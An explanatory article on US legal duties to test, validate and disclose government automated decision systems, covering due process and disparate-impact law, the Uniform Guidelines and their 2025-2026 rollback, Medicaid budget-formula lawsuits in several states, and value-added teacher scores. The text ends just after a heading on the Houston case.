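# Legal duties to test and document automated decision systems in government benefits, employment and criminal risk assessment

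## The systems, the kinds of analysis and the law before 2010

An automated decision system is software, from a fixed formula to a machine-learning model, that makes or shapes decisions about people. Governments use these systems to set welfare and disability benefits, evaluate public employees and job applicants, and rate the risk that a defendant or prisoner will reoffend. From about 2012, lawsuits exposed serious faults in several of them. Legislatures and agencies in North America and Europe have since created legal duties to test the systems, document them, or at least disclose that they exist.

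Idaho's Medicaid program, which pays for the care of people with low incomes or disabilities, used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. The Houston school district rated its teachers with a score computed from their students' standardized test results. Courts in several American states consult COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.

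These systems have little in common as software, and a budget formula may be no more than arithmetic. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley 2021), a survey of research, explains that scholars group them under the term "automated decision-making system" because it draws attention to the job a system does, which is to assist or replace human judgment. Even a simple explicit formula can do that job. The definition matters legally because a law that covers only machine learning would miss many benefit formulas. A New York City task force set up in 2018 could not agree for its first several months on what it was studying, including whether an Excel spreadsheet could count.

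The practice is also older than the terms now used for it. Levy and colleagues trace it to the operations research of the Second World War and to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that began with studies for the US Air Force and later took its methods to city governments. In their account, the tools are now more deeply embedded in government and repeat any flaws they contain more uniformly.

### Why lawyers began to compare them

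On June 22, 2018, lawyers who had sued over systems in all three fields met for a workshop at New York University. The AI Now Institute ran the workshop with a law school center and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and reported on it in *Litigating Algorithms* (2018). The lawyers had worked in separate areas of law but found that they had faced the same two obstacles.

One problem was secrecy, because agencies had bought or licensed their tools from private vendors that treated the designs as trade secrets. When Houston's teachers asked to see how their scores were calculated, the district told them that the code belonged to someone else. The other problem was a lack of testing. Many states had chosen a benefits tool that was already used in another state and built on that state's historical data, then applied it to their own residents. Technical experts at the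 workshop thought that agencies could have limited some of the harm in the benefits cases sooner by testing the outputs at the start.

The criminal case at the workshop concerned a violence risk assessment for juveniles in Washington, D.C. It had been in use since 2004, and judges and lawyers had assumed that someone had checked whether it worked. Nobody challenged it until 2018. When public defenders looked for the research behind it, they found two studies, one 20 years old and the other an unpublished master's thesis, and neither showed that the tool worked. The judge excluded the assessment under the *Daubert* standard, the test federal courts apply to the reliability of expert evidence.

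The AI Now Institute called for "robust assessment" before and during use, with outside audits where needed and the same standards for vendors' tools. It also wanted consequences for agencies that failed to keep the information a later lawsuit would need. In *Current Strategies for Litigating Government Use of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, its summary of the day, the institute added that most agencies invest very little in preserving procedural protections when software takes over from people. This account gives the plaintiffs' side, largely from lawyers who had some success. A handful of cases cannot show how common untested systems were, but these cases do show that systems with large effects on people's lives could run for years without a test.

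### Five kinds of analysis

"Assessment" and "audit" are loose words, and the laws in this field use them for quite different exercises. Five are worth keeping apart.

| Analysis | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Validation: a test of whether a tool measures or predicts what it claims to, on the population where the agency uses it | How accurate the tool is, and how often it errs in each direction | Whether the tool aims at the right thing |
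| Bias audit: a comparison of results across groups such as race or sex, usually by someone independent of the maker | Gaps between groups in selection rates or error rates | Why the gap exists, or whether the tool works for anyone |
| Impact assessment: a written analysis, normally made before use, of purpose, data, likely effects and safeguards | What the agency expected, and what it failed to consider | Actual performance, unless someone also runs a test |
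| Inventory: a list, usually public, of the systems government bodies use | That a system exists and who runs it | Whether it works, or what the list leaves out |
| Expert inspection of code and data | Programming errors, missing factors, bad inputs | Effects on people once officials act on the output |

Of these analyses, validation is the most demanding test of accuracy, but it can't show whether a tool predicts the right thing. Levy and colleagues discuss the Silicon Valley Triage Tool, which a California county built to predict which homeless people would cost public services the most in the coming year, so that it could offer them housing first. High cost may track high need, but prioritizing people by cost may leave out young people, who cost little now and may suffer longer, and groups that cost less for reasons unrelated to need.

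Validation also depends on place, since a score that works on one state's residents may fail on another's. This is why workshop participants worried about the borrowed benefits tools. In criminal justice, some outcomes are also missing, because when a judge detains a person based on a high score, nobody learns whether that person would have offended if released.

For tools that sort people into two groups, validation and many bias audits count two kinds of error. A false positive is a person the tool flags who lacks the predicted trait, such as fraud or reoffending. A false negative is a person who has the trait but whom the tool misses. Suppose 10,000 people claim a benefit and 100 of them commit fraud. A tool flags 90 of the 100 and misses 10, a false negative rate of 10%. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest claimants, a false positive rate of 5%. Of the 585 people flagged, 495, or about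 85%, did nothing wrong. When a trait is rare, even a fairly accurate tool can flag mostly people who lack it. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether the agency then phones the people flagged, for example, or stops their payments.

A care budget does not fit this scheme because the formula produces an amount, not a yes or no. The corresponding error is a budget that is too low or too high for the person's needs.

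A bias audit can compare selection rates between groups without testing whether a system identifies people who can do the job. Choosing applicants by lottery, for example, would pass almost any such comparison. The auditor also needs to know each person's group, which requires records that an agency may not keep.

Expert inspection can find faults that statistical analysis can miss. In an Arkansas case, experts found that the home care system did not properly account for cerebral palsy or diabetes. They also found that programmers had made several errors when they coded its rules. The AI Now Institute treats the rules and the code as separate targets for a lawsuit, because correct code would still have carried out defective rules. Inspection also has limits. Houston's vendor gave the teachers' expert only tightly restricted access, and the expert concluded that nobody could interpret the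 system.

An inventory is the least ambitious of the five, but the others depend on it. Levy and colleagues note that New York's task force had trouble even discussing its subject, partly because the city was reluctant to provide data on the systems it already ran.

### Due process: the right to contest a decision

The lawyers in these early cases used older law because they had no statute about algorithms to rely on. They chiefly used the constitutional guarantee of due process, which entitles people in the United States to fair procedure before government takes away their liberty or property. Property here includes benefits that a person is legally entitled to, and a public job from which the law allows dismissal only for cause.

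New York City used to cut off welfare payments and offer a full hearing only afterward. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the hearing must come first, because a person who is wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while waiting. The Court also required that recipients get timely notice with reasons and a chance to speak and to confront adverse witnesses. The decision maker must be impartial, rely only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and state the reasons for the result.

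*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) narrowed this. George Eldridge had lost Social Security disability benefits without a prior hearing, and the Court held that this did not violate due process. Courts have since weighed three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of error under the existing procedure and the probable value of additional safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

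Suppose a state replaces a nurse's judgment with a formula, and the formula cuts a disabled woman's home care from 40 hours a week to 28. Her interest in keeping those hours is strong, because without help she may not be able to get out of bed or eat, and she may have to move to an institution. Her situation is therefore closer to that of the welfare recipients in *Goldberg* than to that of Eldridge, whose benefits did not depend on financial need.

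Testing matters for the second factor. The Court thought the risk of error in Eldridge's case fairly low because the decision rested on routine medical reports by physicians. A state that has never validated its formula does not know what the risk is. Under *Mathews*, courts must also consider error across the general run of cases, not only in the case at hand. For a formula, that inquiry is close to a validation study. Among additional safeguards, a notice listing her recorded answers and how each affected the hours would let her catch a wrong entry. A hearing would add much less if the hearing officer had to accept the formula's result.

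On the third factor, the state can cite savings, consistency and the expense of thousands of hearings. Publishing the formula costs little by comparison, unless a contract requires the state to keep it secret. The AI Now Institute reported that due process arguments worked particularly well against that kind of secrecy, since the public has a strong claim to know how officials calculate benefits.

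Due process gives a person the means to contest a decision but does not directly oblige an agency to test its software before use. Evidence about testing reaches a court only after someone has lost something and found a lawyer. A state can answer a challenge based on poor notice by correcting its letters without changing its formula, and the AI Now Institute expected such challenges to become harder as the systems spread and gained acceptance.

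### Disparate impact and the duty to validate job tests

Employment law came much closer to a duty to test. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and Congress extended it to state and local governments in 1972. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The decision established disparate impact, the doctrine that a rule or tool can violate Title VII by disadvantaging a protected group, even unintentionally.

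This protection comes from statute. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Court held that the Constitution does not forbid a neutral law merely because it burdens one race more than another. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out the three steps a claim now follows in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). First, the worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity." If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

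In 1978 four federal agencies turned the doctrine into testing instructions, the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) in the Code of Federal Regulations. One of the four was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The agencies wanted the same principles to govern the federal government as other employers, and the Guidelines also apply to state and local governments. They cover any test or other selection procedure that an employer uses as a basis for hiring, promotion, demotion or retention. That wording applies whether a person or a computer does the scoring, and in *Title VII and AI* (2023) the EEOC discussed how to assess adverse impact in artificial intelligence tools.

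The central rule, in the text as the EEOC (1978) adopted it, is that a procedure with an adverse impact on any race, sex or ethnic group counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, or meets a separate provision for cases where validation is not feasible or not necessary. The employer can validate in three ways:

- A criterion-related study uses data to show that scores predict, or correlate significantly with, important elements of job performance.
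- A content study shows that the test represents important parts of the job, as a typing test does for a typist.
- A construct study shows that the test measures a trait, such as spatial reasoning, that matters for doing the job well.

As part of the study the employer should also look for alternatives with less adverse impact.

The agencies used the four-fifths rule to decide whether there was an adverse impact. Under this rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest selection rate. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a Supreme Court case about a written test for promotion in a state welfare agency, 206 of 259 white candidates passed (79.5%), as did 26 of 48 Black candidates (54.2%). The impact ratio was 54.2 / 79.5 = 0.68, well below 0.8. If five more Black candidates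 had passed, it would have been 0.81.

The rule has exceptions because of that sensitivity. With small numbers, a low ratio may be due to chance, so the agencies can look at results over a longer period or from similar places. With large numbers, a ratio can pass even though the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. For example, if 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply and the selection rates are 60% and 50%, the ratio is 0.83, which is above the 0.8 threshold. Under the Guidelines, such a difference can still amount to adverse impact if it is significant in practice as well as statistically.

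*Teal* also dealt with selection in stages. The agencies had said they would usually leave the separate parts of a hiring process alone if its final result showed no adverse impact. Connecticut promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones, and argued that this result was a defense to the claim. The Court disagreed, holding that the people who failed the test had lost their chance at that point and could sue over it. The holding is directly relevant to software that screens applicants before any person sees them.

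The Guidelines impose only a limited duty to test. An employer need not validate a procedure that shows no adverse impact, even if the procedure is useless. The Guidelines do not cover age or disability. They set no fixed date for repeating a validation study, and under certain conditions an employer may rely on a study from the test's publisher. They also are not ordinary binding regulations, because Title VII lets the EEOC make rules with the force of law only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. Their influence came from the agencies' readiness to sue and the courts' willingness to consult them. Their provision on missing records is unusually strong. If an employer has kept no data on impact and employs too few members of a group for the relevant labor market, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the lack of data.

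### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

The federal government has since turned against this body of law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, as JURIST reported in *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). That August the Justice Department ended a 1981 court decree that had required federal agencies to get permission before using hiring tests. The decree resulted from a suit by Black and Hispanic applicants. In December 2025 the department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money. Those regulations apply to police forces, courts and other bodies the department funds, so the change also affects criminal risk tools.

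On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the Guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional. Its main argument is that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. Its leading example is a public employer, the city of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out a firefighter promotion exam on which white candidates had done best. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated by doing so. The office would presume that selection procedures are job-related and condemn only irrational or arbitrary ones. It also objects to the paperwork, counting 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study alone.

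The complaint about paperwork has some merit, and an agency could address it by writing simpler rules. The constitutional argument would have a much larger effect, because an unvalidated score from a vendor would probably pass if an employer need only show that a tool is rational or helpful. The office relies heavily on Supreme Court decisions from 2026 about voting rights, and it is uncertain whether courts will apply that reasoning to employment. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, takes the opposite view of the law's purpose. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that Title VII sets the right test for any screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires, and that this test is one of the few checks on automated hiring until Congress acts.

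Other agencies acted quickly. In July 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, deleted the Guidelines from its regulations. It kept the requirements that selection methods be job-related and rest on sound job analysis, but federal agencies no longer have the Guidelines' method of proving that their selection methods are job-related. In August the Labor Department issued a rule in the Federal Register (2026) rescinding its regulations under an executive order on federal contractors. The department's own copy of the Guidelines rests partly on that order.

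The EEOC plans to go further and has put rescission of the Guidelines on its regulatory agenda for the coming year, according to the National Law Review. The agenda states what the commission intends to do and does not itself change the law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the White House is already reviewing the proposal. The commission has also proposed to stop collecting workforce reports by race and sex, including those from state and local governments and school systems, according to the law firm Cooley's *EEOC Proposes to Eliminate EEO-1 Reporting* (2026).

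The statute has not changed. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the June opinion is neither a court ruling nor legislation and binds only the EEOC. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the 1991 text, and some state laws still require employers to collect the data, as Bloomberg Government reported in *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*. State and local employers face a lower risk of federal suits, however, because the Justice Department is the federal body that sues them under Title VII.

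## Benefit formulas and fraud flags in American courts, from 2012

Disabled people on Medicaid had no equivalent of the Uniform Guidelines when states began to set their care by formula. Their lawyers argued from due process and the general rules on how agencies make regulations. In Idaho, this led to a ruling on the quality of the formula itself. Elsewhere, the lawyers mostly won on narrower grounds, such as an uninformative notice, which left the state free to choose the next tool.

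### Idaho: a formula built on a fifth of its data

Idaho's program supports roughly 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. Once a year an assessor visits, fills in a form of about six pages on matters such as feeding, toileting and mobility, and enters the answers into the state's software. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains that the software starts from a fixed sum called the constant and adds or subtracts dollars for each answer. For one woman, K.C., the constant for 2011–2012 was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments to reach her budget. She then had to plan a year of services within that budget.

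Participants could have checked such a formula with a pocket calculator if they had known the dollar amounts, but they did not. In July 2011 the state changed the formula's weights, variables and constant, according to a case summary on Midpage, and many budgets fell. The notices gave the new amount but no reason for it. The complaint, posted by the ACLU of Idaho (2019), describes cuts of up to 42%. When the ACLU, a civil rights group, asked for the method, the state called it a trade secret, even though the state had built the formula itself. The Associated Press (2016) reported that officials later offered to show 12 residents the budget information if they promised to keep it confidential. The residents refused and went ahead with the lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

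They sued in January 2012. The court restored budgets to their level before July 2011 and ordered the state to hand over the documents behind its calculations. It also rejected two versions of the state's notice, and in 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, agreed that the state must explain in its notice why a budget has gone down. Until then *K.W.* had been about the notices, but it became a case about the formula because the documents and the staff's testimony showed how the state had made it.

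The state started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010. Staff threw out about 1,300 of them as plainly wrong. Of those left, 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems. Others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one with an annual budget of $24 million, and 243 lacked complete totals for paid claims. Staff loaded 998 records into the statistical software, which could use only 733, or 21% of the original set. The state did not find out why the software had rejected the rest until a later analysis showed that they lacked crucial assessment data.

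The state replied that 733 records were still enough for a statistically significant result. That addresses random error but not bias. If records are missing for reasons connected to where people live or what care they need, a formula built on the rest will be inaccurate for those people, however many records remain. The state's own analyst had found that the region around the city of Caldwell was underrepresented in the data, probably because local record keeping had changed. The US District Court for the District of Idaho reasoned more simply that so many known errors suggested unknown ones and poor quality control.

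Officials estimated that the tool gave an inadequate budget to between 10% and 15% of participants, or hundreds of people. They defended it on the grounds that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. The court replied that some participants could still face serious shortfalls. Staff knew that they needed to recalculate the formula every year but had not done so. They had never checked how many people received too little, or whether the tool was cutting budgets arbitrarily. The state also abolished a process in which officials reconsidered the tool's figure and had raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed. People with good grounds for complaint were presumably more likely to request a review, so 62% is not the tool's error rate. It is still a bad sign, and abolishing the process left the tool with less human review.

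The remaining appeal process could not make up for this. A participant could get more money only by showing a need related to "health and safety", a phrase that neither the legislature nor the agency had defined. Officials denied requests without giving reasons, and the hearing officer could not change a budget. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator. Part of the budget also depended on a 20-page scoring booklet, from which the assessor copied points by hand onto worksheets. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars, yet the state kept the booklet out of hearings because its publisher held the copyright.

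In March 2016 the court weighed the *Mathews* factors and found several violations. Its most unusual holding was that the budget tool's unreliability "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", which made the lack of testing part of the constitutional violation. The judge ordered the state to prepare a plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers to improve the tool and test it regularly. The state also had to define "health and safety", give reasons, let people use the booklet in appeals, and find each participant a competent helper before it confirmed a cut. The two sides' experts disagreed about what an accurate formula would look like, and the judge left them to work it out.

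### Ten years of repairs

The parties settled later in 2016. The state agreed to build a new budget tool, with a goal of finishing within 24 months. In the meantime, participants' budgets would stay at the highest level they had received since July 1, 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* page, which adds that Medicaid will pay a trained helper if they appeal. The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* notes that participants can also copy the whole scoring booklet.

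In 2019 the AI Now Institute brought some of the lawyers from its first workshop back to New York to ask what their victories had achieved. According to *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report* (Richardson, Schultz and Southerland, 2019), the Idaho settlement's requirement that the state keep consulting people in the program had mattered more than the work on the formula. Staff who talked to participants began to see faults throughout the program, including in its services and payment rates, and only a few of the resulting reforms concerned the software. The state then asked for five more years. The plaintiffs' lawyers would agree only if new participants got the same protections as existing ones, and the state refused.

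The new tool was to use a commercial assessment called the SIS-A, from the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had compared three assessments before the state chose it, but nobody seems to have asked whether participants could read the user's manual. The lawyers asked in 2021, and the publisher refused. In 2023 a federal magistrate judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout the budget process "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process," as quoted by the ACLU of Idaho. The publisher then stopped working with the state. At the time, 20 other states and the District of Columbia were using the SIS-A, according to the Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023). The ruling did not require any of them to give participants access to the manual.

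By then the state had missed a court deadline of June 2022. *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the District of Idaho, held the department in contempt for this, though the judge thought it a close call. The judge found the choice of the SIS-A reasonable but faulted the department for deciding alone to delay the new tool because pandemic funding rules would have required running two assessments side by side. The court ordered the department to pay a year of the plaintiffs' legal fees for monitoring. The judge, who had presided for more than 13 years, wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise agreements meant to reform whole departments of state government.

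Testing had progressed no further than the tool itself. Nine years after the order for regular testing, Idaho had no approved plan for carrying it out. The department had drafted a plan, but the plaintiffs rejected it, and the department did not ask the court to approve it, though it could have.

A court-appointed special master now oversees the search for a replacement. By September 2025 the state had a shortlist of three assessments and planned to have participants and parents rate them, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!* (2025). In February 2026 the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare published its final recommendation, and in October it posted information about a "LON pilot". The delay has put at risk the money lawmakers provided in 2022 for better services to go with the new tool. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget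 Reduction Option Overview* (2026) describes the project as "back to square one" and lists that funding as a possible cut, since the changes it was for are "no longer relevant".

In practice, the lawsuit has helped participants mainly by freezing their budgets. The freeze has lasted far longer than anyone planned, and it does not depend on any formula being correct.

### Arkansas: losing on notice, then changing the tool

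For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas had used their own judgment to set the hours of home care for people with physical disabilities, up to 56 a week. In January 2016 the state began using an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, to set the hours instead. A nurse still visited, but only to ask the patient 286 questions. The algorithm then sorted people into levels of need, each with a fixed number of hours. According to a press report collected by the AI Incident Database, a single point in the scoring could change the outcome.

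Most people could now get at most five hours a day. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, the plaintiffs said that their hours had fallen by 43% on average. A Midpage summary lists the consequences for them: going without food, lying in soiled clothing, missed treatments, and a higher risk of falls.

Seven of them sued in January 2017, and lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas had to analyze the system in detail to understand it. Their experts found faults in both the rules and the code, which require different remedies. The agency can fix a defective rule only by adopting a new one, but it can correct a coding error without changing its policy. Until it corrects the error, it is violating its own regulation.

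The sources disagree about the origin of the best-known error, which involved cerebral palsy and diabetes. The AI Now Institute attributes it to the rules. The Markup (2020), a technology news organization, attributes it to the vendor that implemented the tool and reports that it reduced the hours of hundreds of people. In both accounts, the error was discovered only through a lawsuit.

The state courts ruled only on whether the public had received proper notice of the new rule. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven plaintiffs, because they were likely to show that the state's notice had never mentioned RUGs. In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, agreed and barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. Because the rulings did not depend on how well the algorithm worked, they allowed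 the state to bring back even a defective one after giving proper notice.

It nearly did so within the week, when a committee of legislators approved the department's emergency rule, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reported. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt, but the state's supreme court later overturned the contempt order. The department had a reason to hurry, because it needed some way to allocate hours and the federal Medicaid agency had told it that it could not go back to relying on nurses' judgment. In an email quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, a federal official wrote that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion." Arkansas had obtained federal approval for its program on the understanding that it would adopt an objective tool, the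 Arkansas Department of Human Services explains in its history of the case. As far as the record of this case shows, the federal government did not also require evidence that the formula worked.

The replacement was better in some ways. Nurses regained modest discretion over hours, and the state shielded some of the most severely disabled people from cuts. But the new assessment also determined who could be in the program at all, and Richardson and colleagues report that about 30% of participants were found ineligible under it. The agency had changed only how it assessed people, while the eligibility criteria and the clients' health had stayed the same. Running both assessments on the same people would have revealed the difference before anyone lost care. Without that comparison, it is hard to say which assessment was more accurate, though the agency needed a good reason to reverse years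 of its own eligibility decisions.

Three Arkansas Medicaid recipients sued state officials. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Huge win for Medicaid recipients in the federal 8th Circuit Court* (2022), they had been getting between 30 and 33 hours of care a week until the new system ended one client's care and sharply cut the others'. Sovereign immunity, the rule that protects states from many suits for money, normally stops people from recovering benefits they wrongly lost. The lawyers therefore sued the officials as individuals, and in December 2022 a federal appeals court let the claims go ahead. The state settled for almost $500,000. According to the lawyers' account in *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, it also agreed to repair its appeals process, explain cuts better and track key statistics. The promise to track statistics, which came from a dispute over notices and hearings, is the closest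 thing to a monitoring duty in the Arkansas cases.

### Oregon: a budget cut written into the tool

In April 2017 the advocacy group Disability Rights Oregon sued in *C.S. v. Saiki* over sudden cuts in care made without notice or explanation. Richardson and colleagues recount that the state had written an across-the-board 30% reduction in hours into its assessment tool. Oregon had no legal justification to offer and had the Idaho ruling to contend with, so it quickly accepted an order that restored everyone's hours and brought back the earlier version of the tool.

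The software did what the state had told it to do, and there was some evidence that officials knew of the tool's flaws and went ahead under pressure to save money. A legislature has to vote for a 30% cut to home care and defend it, but when the cut was made through an assessment tool, it appeared to each person as a finding about their own needs. Oregon then had two experienced contractors test a new tool for validity and planned to give case managers more discretion to depart from it, but in 2019 nobody yet knew how the new tool would affect people's hours of care.

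*Calculated Need*, a study of Medicaid home care algorithms by the research and advocacy group Upturn, takes this argument much further. A person whom one state considers eligible for home care may not be eligible in many others, and Upturn infers that the tools serve each state's budget and policy goals rather than measure need objectively. It concludes that there are no "good" automated tools for the purpose and that attention to accuracy helps hide the political choice. The inference about budgets and policy goals is persuasive, and Oregon is a clear example, but the conclusion goes too far. States have to divide limited hours somehow, and in Idaho the lead lawyer for the participants told the 2019 workshop that the formula had sometimes corrected the bias of human assessors and sometimes raised people's benefits. Accuracy tests can show that a state is giving people less than its own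 policy promises, even though they can't settle how generous a program should be.

### Michigan and Tennessee: accusation and eligibility

Michigan's MiDAS system flagged unemployment benefit claims for fraud. According to the claimants' complaint in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, the software compared what claimants and employers had reported and sent claimants a questionnaire about any mismatch. If no reply arrived within ten days, the system automatically recorded fraud. The state then demanded repayment with heavy penalties, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

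Fraud requires intent, but a mismatch may come from a clerical error or from the way an employer reports pay. A failure to respond adds little evidence of intent, because the software could not distinguish an honest claimant who never saw the questionnaire from a dishonest one who ignored it. Only an official asking what had happened could have distinguished them, and the design removed that step.

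Claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in *Zynda v. Zimmer* in 2015 and settled in 2017. In *Cahoo*, a federal appeals court in 2019 let due process claims against individual state officials proceed after an early attempt to dismiss them. The case with the largest consequences was in state court. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek money from the state itself for due process violations under Michigan's constitution. Because the claim rested on state law, it avoided the immunity that had forced the Arkansas lawyers to sue individual officials. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement a few months later.

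Tennessee's dispute was over who could get Medicaid at all. The state determined eligibility with TEDS, a system that the consulting firm Deloitte had built. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled in *A.M.C. v. Smith* that the state's Medicaid agency had violated the Medicaid Act, due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act in the way it ended people's coverage. WNYC's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* describes a similar complaint from Michigan, where a disabled woman lost private insurance and then could not get Medicaid because of what an attorney who helped her called an IT error.

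### Whether lawsuits fix the systems

*Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists* (Fraser and Stardust, 2025) is based on interviews with Australian lawyers and policy experts. It argues that litigation did more than any other intervention to expose MiDAS and similar systems abroad, such as Australia's Robodebt, and to bring about change. The American cases support the claim about exposure. Idaho's missing records, Arkansas's coding errors and Oregon's 30% cut all became known because lawsuits gave outsiders access to documents or code.

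At the 2019 workshop, Elizabeth Edwards of the National Health Law Program, a legal advocacy group, described cases in North Carolina, West Virginia and Florida that had followed the same course as the Arkansas case. Lawyers argued mainly about notice and procedure, and in some recent cases judges had seemed unwilling to examine the tools at all. Their reluctance is reasonable, because a judge can see that a letter gives no reasons just by reading it, but judging a formula means choosing between statisticians. Even the Idaho court, which did rule on the formula, did not choose between them.

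Better notices help the people who appeal. Edwards pointed out that they do nothing about wrong decisions that discourage people from appealing, so those people's hours stay low. Richardson and colleagues report that Arkansas sometimes failed to continue care during an appeal, although due process requires it, while citing the right to appeal as a reason it needed no further oversight. An agency that relies on appeals to find its errors will hear least from people who cannot read the notice. An Idaho service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not.

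Litigation can also hinder testing. Idaho's program manager testified that the department had always meant to test its budget tool, but had stopped on legal advice once the case began. The advice is understandable, since a bad result would have gone straight to the plaintiffs. But the lawsuit was then part of the reason the state ran an untested formula for years. A statute requiring tests on a fixed schedule would take that choice away from an agency's lawyers.

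Lawsuits like these are also slow and expensive. By 2016 the Idaho plaintiffs' lawyers had earned $400,234 in fees for four years' work, excluding the motions that won the ruling on the formula. The Arkansas case was not a class action, so its lawyers also ran a publicity campaign to help people the early orders did not cover. That campaign may have achieved as much as the judgment. After mass terminations under the new tool, legislators ordered a review of the system and its vendor contracts, and several wanted to cancel the contracts. Richardson and colleagues conclude that advocates should judge a lawsuit by whether the agency changes, and should track vendors that take a defective system from one state to another.

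Since then one federal appeals court has made even the notice cases harder to bring. Gillian Filyaw sued Nebraska officials, claiming that a 2024 notice ending her Medicaid coverage violated due process. According to ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*, the Eighth Circuit, which also covers Arkansas, held in August 2025 that she had alleged no ongoing violation of the law and that sovereign immunity therefore barred the relief she wanted. Filyaw asked the Supreme Court to resolve a disagreement among the appeals courts on this point. Her case did not involve a formula, but the reasoning could apply to people whose benefits a formula has already ended. They would have to sue an official personally, as the Arkansas clients did, or find a state court as receptive as Michigan's.

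## Teacher scores in court in the 2010s

Public school teachers could make the same due process argument as the Medicaid recipients, except that the property at stake was a job. Between 2010 and 2015, many states passed laws that made test scores or similar student measures part of a teacher's evaluation. Unions responded with more than a dozen lawsuits (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). Judges generally let governments use a poor measure. The teachers' most important win came in Houston, where they could lose their jobs over a score that nobody outside the vendor could check.

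### How a value-added score works

Ranking teachers by their students' raw results would mostly reward those who start the year with strong students. Value-added scoring tries to remove that advantage. A statistical model predicts each student's test result from earlier results, and the teacher gets the average gap between the actual and predicted results. In simplified form:

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)$$

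Here $n$ is the number of students, $y_i$ is a student's actual result and $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted one. Take a teacher with five students:

| Student | Predicted | Actual | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 63 | +3 |
| B | 65 | 66 | +1 |
| C | 70 | 74 | +4 |
| D | 75 | 73 | −2 |
| E | 80 | 84 | +4 |

The gaps add up to 10, so the teacher's score is +2. If student E has a fever on the day of the test and gets 64, the teacher's score falls to −2, which is below average, although the teaching was the same. In a class of 25, the same fever would have lowered the score by 0.8 points instead of 4.

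If chance moves individual students' results by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the average for a class of $n$ students has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{n}$, which is 4.5 points for five students and 2 points for 25. Larger classes or several years of data reduce this error but not bias. For example, if the model predicts scores that are too high for students already near the top of the test, their teachers will lose points every year.

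Real models are more elaborate. Florida's model used attendance and disability status as well as earlier scores, according to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Cook v. Bennett* (2015). The model separated a teacher's effect from a "common school component", which covered factors such as the principal and the neighborhood, and then added half of that component back to the teacher's score. How much credit a teacher deserves for the school's effect is a policy judgment that can't be settled with the test data.

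### Houston: firing by a score nobody could reproduce

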